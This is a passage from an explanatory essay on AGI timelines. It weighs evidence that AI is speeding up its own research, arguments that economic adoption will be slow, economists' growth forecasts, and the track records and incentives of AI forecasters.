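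A shortage of computing power could also slow the loop later. In the formula, more labour always helps, and 1,000 times the labour gives about 45 times the research effort. In other models, labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, and extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Davidson thinks the results from Anthropic count against the most extreme view, that faster researchers hardly matter unless compute grows faster too. The results don't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large models, so researchers could not find them without larger training runs.

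Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks is redacted.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more researchers and buying more computers, which made up for the growing difficulty of each discovery. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra concludes that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. If that contribution levelled off, progress would gradually slow towards the old rate.

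She also uses this point to estimate how much AI must already be helping. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made algorithmic progress perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so she squares this figure to get a labour speed-up of about four to nine times. After several months at the faster pace, the required speed-up would be higher, maybe tenfold. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which she takes as rough support for her estimate.

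Tadepalli finds such numbers too large to believe and concludes instead that AI can't be the main reason progress has doubled. Doubling progress that way would require staff to work ten times as fast, and they plainly don't.

### How far to trust reports from staff

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees clicked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it uninformative because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity.

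The best-known demonstration of that difficulty is a trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced software developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

AI tools have improved greatly since then, and the trial is no longer good evidence that they slow programmers down. In METR's follow-up of February 2026, AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which is probably an underestimate. The trial is still a reason to be wary of self-reports, but developers in it overestimated their speed by a factor of only about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a reported 12-fold speed-up to 8-fold. For the true speed-up to be much smaller than that, the polls would have to be misleading in some other way too, perhaps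 because employees were thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

Tadepalli tests the reports by asking what staff would give up to keep AI. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing AI. He doubts its researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model, and the answers leave out whatever it contributed. The total speed-up compared with having no AI must therefore be larger, though it would have to be far larger to reach 7.

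Counts of output have similar problems. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments.

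Biased reports can still show a trend. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up of coding rose from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that if employees exaggerate by about the same amount in each survey, AI's contribution must still have grown quickly. This is reasonable, provided that enthusiasm for each new model doesn't increase the exaggeration.

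### One company's progress

METR's estimate falls from 2 to about 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, METR says, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the wider trend a poor guide to Anthropic's.

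The evidence for steady acceleration also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That interpretation no longer fits the data once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models.

If AI were the main driver of progress, the company with the best internal AI should be pulling away from the others. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind has instead caught up on public benchmarks, although its own results on research automation look less impressive than Anthropic's. This evidence is suggestive but far from decisive, because Anthropic may be holding back stronger models, and a company that is behind can often copy what the leader has shown to be possible.

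Another possible cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. They first appeared in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes about a year of them. They can explain why progress sped up after 2024, but they are a less natural explanation for a further doubling after October 2025.

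Davidson observes that anyone who accepts the measured speed-up in progress but doubts that AI supplied much extra labour needs another explanation. If hiring and experiment compute did not speed up either, ordinary research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. Davidson now thinks that AI will automate its own research much sooner than he had expected, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

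### From AI research to everything else

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would not itself be AGI, to lead quickly to top-expert-dominating AI, because it could do the research needed to build such a system. Tadepalli replies that METR's findings are no evidence for this step. People who expect AGI late often think that progress outside AI research will depend on data that takes time to collect, or on skills that no program can score. Someone with that view could accept all of METR's findings without changing their AGI forecast.

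He is right that the findings are not direct evidence about this step, but they are evidence about when it could begin. A forecaster who expected a ten-year gap between automated AI research and AGI should therefore now expect AGI earlier, unless they also lengthen the gap. That forecaster would still expect AGI in the late 2030s.

### What forecasters expected

Before 2026, most forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a small pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Tripling meant that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, counting both greater computing power and better algorithms.

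The groups nearly agreed when they imagined AI that outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. So the superforecasters seem to have mainly doubted that AI would become that capable. Success on day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

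A doubling at one company does not meet the survey's definition of a tripling, and the two comparison periods differ. But Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates a faster trend from early 2024. METR's doubling is relative to that faster trend, so progress at Anthropic may be more than twice the 2018–2024 pace, which would bring it closer to a tripling.

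LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was also about AI research, though the published highlights give no direct probability of acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the improvement was smaller than it looked.

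The panel also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. Chips will become more efficient too, but if AI multiplies research labour much faster than companies can add computing power, the shortage of compute for experiments will get worse.

In the pilot survey, experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow from an acceleration in AI progress than about whether it would happen. For each of several extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained. The superforecasters thought that physical and technical barriers,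 and people's efforts to intervene, would prevent such abrupt changes even if AI progressed very rapidly.

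## The argument that adoption will be slow

AI could automate its own research within a few years and still take decades to transform the economy. The best-known case for this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, at a pace that depends mostly on people and institutions. They don't mean that its effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

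The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages between a discovery and its effects on society. Narayanan illustrates them with programming in a set of slides based on the essay and with the same title.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
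| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products and learn how | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation of software |

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes the economy only when people use it, so every invention has to pass through the later stages.
2. Those stages take years, because staff have to learn, firms have to reorganise, regulators have to give permission and someone has to install new equipment.
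3. Better AI does little to shorten them, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI.
4. So the economic effects will take decades, even if AI itself improves quickly.

Most people would accept the first two premises, so the dispute is mainly about the third. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change people's minds about their view, because they never predicted that AI would stop improving.

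### The electrification precedent

The usual historical example is the electric motor. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. It took about forty years from the start of the electrical age for that share to reach half. These figures are from the economic historian Paul David, as summarised in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* reports that electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930.

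The large gains came only when firms redesigned their factories. History News Network describes how they moved production onto a single floor, gave each worker a small motor, and changed training and contracts so that workers could make more decisions. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David as saying that industry first had to build up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers". American manufacturing productivity then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, four decades after electricity went on sale.

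Some firms gained much sooner. Damron studied North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926 and found that the ones that electrified became more productive than the ones that did not. So national statistics can stay flat for years while early adopters become more productive.

The precedent of electrification makes a long delay believable, but it is weak evidence that AI's delay will last forty years. It required power stations, wiring and new buildings, whereas AI reaches many workers through computers they already have. The IMF (2025) points out that computing and communications technology raised productivity much faster in its early years than steam did in its own, and concludes that society has become better at exploiting new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery removes one delay, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

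### The position in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of adoption. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take six. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall only from ten years to six.

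But they also ask whether regulators could change the trial process, or whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. If so, the length of the delay depends partly on policy, and history is a less reliable guide to it.

They have also begun to focus more on AI that improves itself. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to this and that their thesis would hold even if it happened, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. They now plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research.

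### The case for faster adoption

People who expect rapid change point out that AI has already spread quickly. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Shimabukuro (2026), generative AI reached 53% of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 88% of organisations now use AI. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generative AI helped with only about 3.4% of American work hours in 2024. Its baseline for growth in American labour productivity in 2025 was an unremarkable 1.9% a year.

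These figures are compatible, because an organisation counts as a user even if its staff rarely open the software. Narayanan and Kapoor say that much of the talk about rapid adoption confuses access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Surveys found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. These examples are now dated, and the systems involved were much weaker than today's.

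Competition might force firms to adopt AI faster, since a company that uses it to halve its costs can undercut slower rivals and take their customers. But *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on how quickly AI could transform society, argues that even AI companies, which have every incentive to get their systems into use, still have to deal with court cases, regulation and old computer systems. Competition should therefore speed up adoption more in areas like software, where a firm can act alone, than in areas where it needs someone else's permission. Competition can also cancel out the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, the lawyers become more productive but the case doesn't end any sooner.

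A more serious challenge to the third premise is that very capable AI might remove the obstacles itself. Factories took decades to electrify partly because people had to rebuild them and learn a new way of working. AI that could take instructions like a new employee might need much less reorganisation, and new firms could design their work around it. It could also plan the reorganisation of older firms, replace their software and prepare their applications to regulators.

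Kapoor and colleagues call the extreme version of this view technological determinism, and object that it treats superintelligence as all-powerful and so never examines the obstacles. That criticism is fair, but a moderate version of the view assumes only that AI can do most of the skilled work involved in adoption. Such AI would shorten delays caused by a lack of expertise or labour, but it could not by itself shorten the wait for a legislature to act or for a drug's side effects to appear. Some delay would probably remain even with superhuman AI, though it could be much shorter than the delay in adopting electricity.

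### What present data can test

Data can show how quickly the share of AI-assisted work is growing, whether firms that adopt AI early pull ahead, and whether national productivity grows faster. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". A sharp break in growth or employment next year would count against that prediction.

No data can yet show whether far more capable AI would remove the obstacles to adoption, because nobody has deployed such AI. Slow adoption of present systems doesn't show this either. Better AI would help little if firms are holding back because reorganising is hard, but it could speed up adoption a great deal if they are holding back because present systems make too many mistakes.

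### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked what would happen to the American economy if AI became very capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Participants divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, similar to those in LEAP's first wave. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

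Participants then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under each scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
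| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even with rapid progress, no group's median forecast comes near the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI consider possible. Economists did expect large effects on work. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

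The median economist thinks that if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, it will be helping with only 24% of work hours that year. When asked why growth would be so modest, economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and many cited electrification, cars and personal computers. Many of them relied on the argument from precedent, so their forecasts are not independent support for it.

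### Capability or economics

Tom Cunningham, an economist who studies AI, concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and calculated how much of the total variance came from each of four sources. These are the shares for growth up to 2030.

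| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

More than four-fifths of the spread in the forecasts comes from individual forecasters' own uncertainty. Of the disagreement between forecasters, 98% is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and only 2% is about how capable AI will become. The pattern is similar for growth in the late 2040s, where disagreement about economic effects accounts for 19.4% of the total spread and disagreement about capability accounts for 0.3%.

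The capability share is so small partly because the economists think capability makes only a moderate difference to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose one economist says 6.7% and another says 20%, and both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it. Their overall forecasts will differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If both instead expected 30% growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 3.7 points. So a panel with more people who expect explosive growth might well have supported Cunningham.

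The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it can't distinguish an economist who expects slow progress from one who expects moderate progress. Correcting for this would probably make little difference, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close (2.0% and 2.6%). A rough calculation puts the share of the total spread that comes from disagreement about AI capabilities at about 2%, up from 0.3%.

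The rapid scenario is a bigger problem because it has no upper limit. One economist might imagine AI that barely fits the description while another imagines superintelligence, and the method would treat the gap in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was limited, because participants' written explanations suggested they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

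The survey has weaknesses too. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. Weighting the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited made little difference to the results. The survey interface prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have biased forecasts towards those rates. The survey closed before most of the advances of 2026.

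Newer evidence about AI might not have changed the economic forecasts much. When LEAP's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, it gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts changed little. This fits the main finding that many people can become more optimistic about AI without expecting a very different economy.

### What slow adoption does to a timeline

Slow adoption delays milestones that depend on AI's economic effects, such as a doubling of the growth rate. It has almost no effect on capability milestones such as HLMI, and little on LEAP's AGI milestone, which a system can meet before it is widely used. Someone could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

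Their argument also implies that ordinary economic figures are poor evidence that AGI is far away. If major economic effects lag capability by decades, one would expect growth of 2.5% whether AGI is two years away or thirty.

Ege Erdil's recent forecasts show that an economic date can be misleading on its own. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which seems much earlier than the "several decades" he argued for in 2025. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

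AI would also reach capability milestones later if AI research faced the same obstacles as the rest of the economy. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, notes that the AI in *AI 2027* becomes superintelligent in relative isolation inside a research lab. But Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from going back and forth between research and real-world use. If they are right, slow adoption would deprive researchers of the experience they need for the next advance.

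Most obstacles to adoption look weak inside an AI company. It can use a new model before releasing it, its staff already know the tools, and it needs few outside permissions to change how they work. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled also suggests that research can speed up well before the wider economy does. A shortage of computing power, which is a separate obstacle from slow adoption, could still hold research back.

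Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that AI research is harder to automate than this suggests. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. But this result reflects a limit on what AI can do, which a better model might overcome without any institution changing. Slow adoption is more likely to delay AI's mastery of other occupations, where AI may need years of data from real workplaces to learn to do the job well.

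## Track records and incentives

The arguments for early and late dates are hard to settle, so a reader might prefer to trust whoever has forecast AI best. Nobody has a successful record on AGI itself, because it has not arrived. But many AGI predictions have already failed, and researchers have recently scored many forecasts about smaller milestones.

### Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and the median for a group of experts. The two then compared the predictions of experts, such as AI researchers and software developers, with those of journalists and other non-experts.

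Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved predictions of human-level AI. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. Experts often disagreed by 50 years.

A popular explanation for why people predict AI in about 20 years is that the date is near enough to make their work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

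The data can't show that all the forecasters were equally bad. AGI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and the rest could not yet be judged. A forecast of AGI "in 20 years" was wrong if made in 1970, but if made in 2012 it meant 2032, which is close to several current medians. The groups were also small. With 62 predictions in one and 33 in the other, a difference of 20 percentage points between the true shares for experts and non-experts could easily go undetected.

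Armstrong had to interpret phrases such as "during this century", and he used dates for partial AI and for superintelligence without adjusting them. People who expected AI in 200 years may also have had little reason to publish a date, which would leave too few late dates in the collection.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Research on expertise finds that people judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasting offers neither condition. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can estimate how long a job will take if it needs only labour and money, but not if it needs a new insight. One of their examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not imminent. They point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem because insight is so hard to foresee.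 In a later study of five famous predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tournaments can provide some of the missing feedback by asking about near events as well as distant ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants, about half experts and half superforecasters, answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the questions covered periods of less than three years, about ten years, and 30 years or more, and participants worked in teams to write persuasive explanations.

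Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organisers instead offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The institute is testing whether these skills are an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

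| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

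The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI but better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

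Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the extended trend.

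Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had found that forecasts similarly underestimated AI progress in contests that began in 2021. Accounts differ on whether experts or forecasters did worse. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters were still too pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

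### Forecasts scored in 2026

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

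| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
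| AI solves a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most, but still far too low. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step. Scores tend to grow by a constant factor while they are low, so the next comparable rise is from 4% to 8%.

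Some of his forecasts were too slow, but his forecast that the leading companies' annualised revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd graded his own forecasts as well as other people's. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him at the time of believing company hype, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious helps his case. Some of the statements he graded were also not formal forecasts. But he reports his own misses with numbers, and several results in the table are so far from the forecasts that stricter grading would hardly change the conclusion.

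The company leaders have a worse record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

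Some of this difference comes from how predictions are scored. One that comes true eight months late counts as a failure on the website but as a small error for Todd. The leaders' records also vary. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". 2026 is now almost over. The same post includes an online commentator's prediction that AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%.

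In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expect AGI soon forecast benchmark results fairly well. The 421 participants, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a software engineering test (88% against 81%) and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Even this group underestimated how quickly AI revenue would grow, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

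### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, which makes it easier to check than most stories about the future. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the ones for 2025, expressing each numerical result as a percentage of the story's pace. Overall, real progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this figure to about 75%.

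In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the 65% estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

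Both are co-authors of *AI 2027*, so they were grading their own predictions, and several of their choices affected the score. They averaged the results by category. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They considered these figures less informative, but the choice between them affects the score more than the July revision did. AI's time horizon in coding was growing at 104% of the pace in one version of their original model, but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

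The individual results behind the score also vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, the story predicted that the best result would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story's prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptive claims to be on pace, including one that AI assistants would struggle to gain widespread use. Descriptive claims are easier to judge leniently than numerical ones, especially when the judges wrote the claims themselves.

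An average pace is also a poor guide to any particular part of the story. According to Lifland and colleagues, the acceleration of AI research, on which the rest of the plot depends, was five months ahead of the story by November.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions for the years up to 2026. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. These rates mean little unless we know how bold the predictions were, because a forecaster who predicts only near-certainties can score close to 100%.

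Outside graders also have to make judgment calls. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The grader marked down his claim that advanced AI would stay proprietary, but acknowledged that it is still true if it refers only to the very best models. When graders publish every verdict with their reasons, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, readers can at least regrade the predictions themselves.

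### From benchmarks to AGI

The case for relying on these records is that they are the only feedback available and that AGI requires many smaller advances first. A group that keeps expecting those advances too late has probably put AGI too late as well, unless it has also made a mistake in the opposite direction. The researchers who predicted a major mathematical result for 2054 have to revise some belief, even if only about how well mathematical ability indicates general ability.

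One way to measure the strength of this evidence is to compare the probabilities that each group gave to what happened. Experts gave Olympiad gold 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, which favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. The four AI results were not independent, because they all depended on language models improving quickly, and someone who was wrong about that would be wrong about all four. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. If the results amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1.

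The tournament also gives direct evidence against the inference, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. That finding was about risk, not the date of AGI, but the early and late forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had also scored about the same. However, 90% of the survey's sample expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison included few people with dates as late as those of LEAP's experts.

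Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They suggest that people feel freer to look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. The pattern could also arise without such bias, because two people can extend the same trend for two years and then disagree about whether a research feedback loop will take over. In either case, their short-term records would be identical and give no reason to choose between their AGI dates.

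The success of simple trend extrapolation is another reason to be cautious about judging AGI forecasts by short-term track records. If the best way to forecast the next two years is to extend the current trend, a good short-term record mainly shows that the forecaster was willing to extend it. An AGI date also depends on how long the trend will continue and what level is high enough to count as AGI, and nobody has been tested on those questions.

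Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) mention the same obstacles in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*: slow feedback and a lack of good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes. Sarma and colleagues call extending track records to long-range questions an open problem. They propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would at least produce more results to score.

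Waiting may not settle the matter quickly. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

A bad forecasting record is more informative than a good one. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimated AI should move their AGI dates earlier unless they can explain why the errors don't matter, but those who predicted benchmark results correctly have not shown that they can predict when AGI will arrive. Choosing between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters hardly matters, because their median AGI dates are only three years apart.

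### Incentives

Track records are so inconclusive that people often judge forecasters, especially the heads of AI companies, by their motives instead. A company that expects AGI in three years can ask investors for more money than one that expects it in 30, and may recruit staff more easily. Some critics think even its warnings work as advertising. The slight over-optimism that Todd found is consistent with this incentive, but he found it in predictions that people could soon check. An incentive to exaggerate should have more effect on claims that nobody can check for years.

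Sceptics can have money at stake as well. Investors are more likely to back Yann LeCun's new company, for example, if they share his doubts about language models.

Reputation can influence forecasts even when the forecaster has nothing to sell. If someone publicly predicts AGI in 2027, everyone will know by 2028 whether they were wrong, but someone who predicts 2060 may never have to defend it. This encourages cautious people to give late dates, particularly in professions where sounding credulous harms their reputation. But an early date attracts more attention, and a little-known forecaster may have little reputation to lose.

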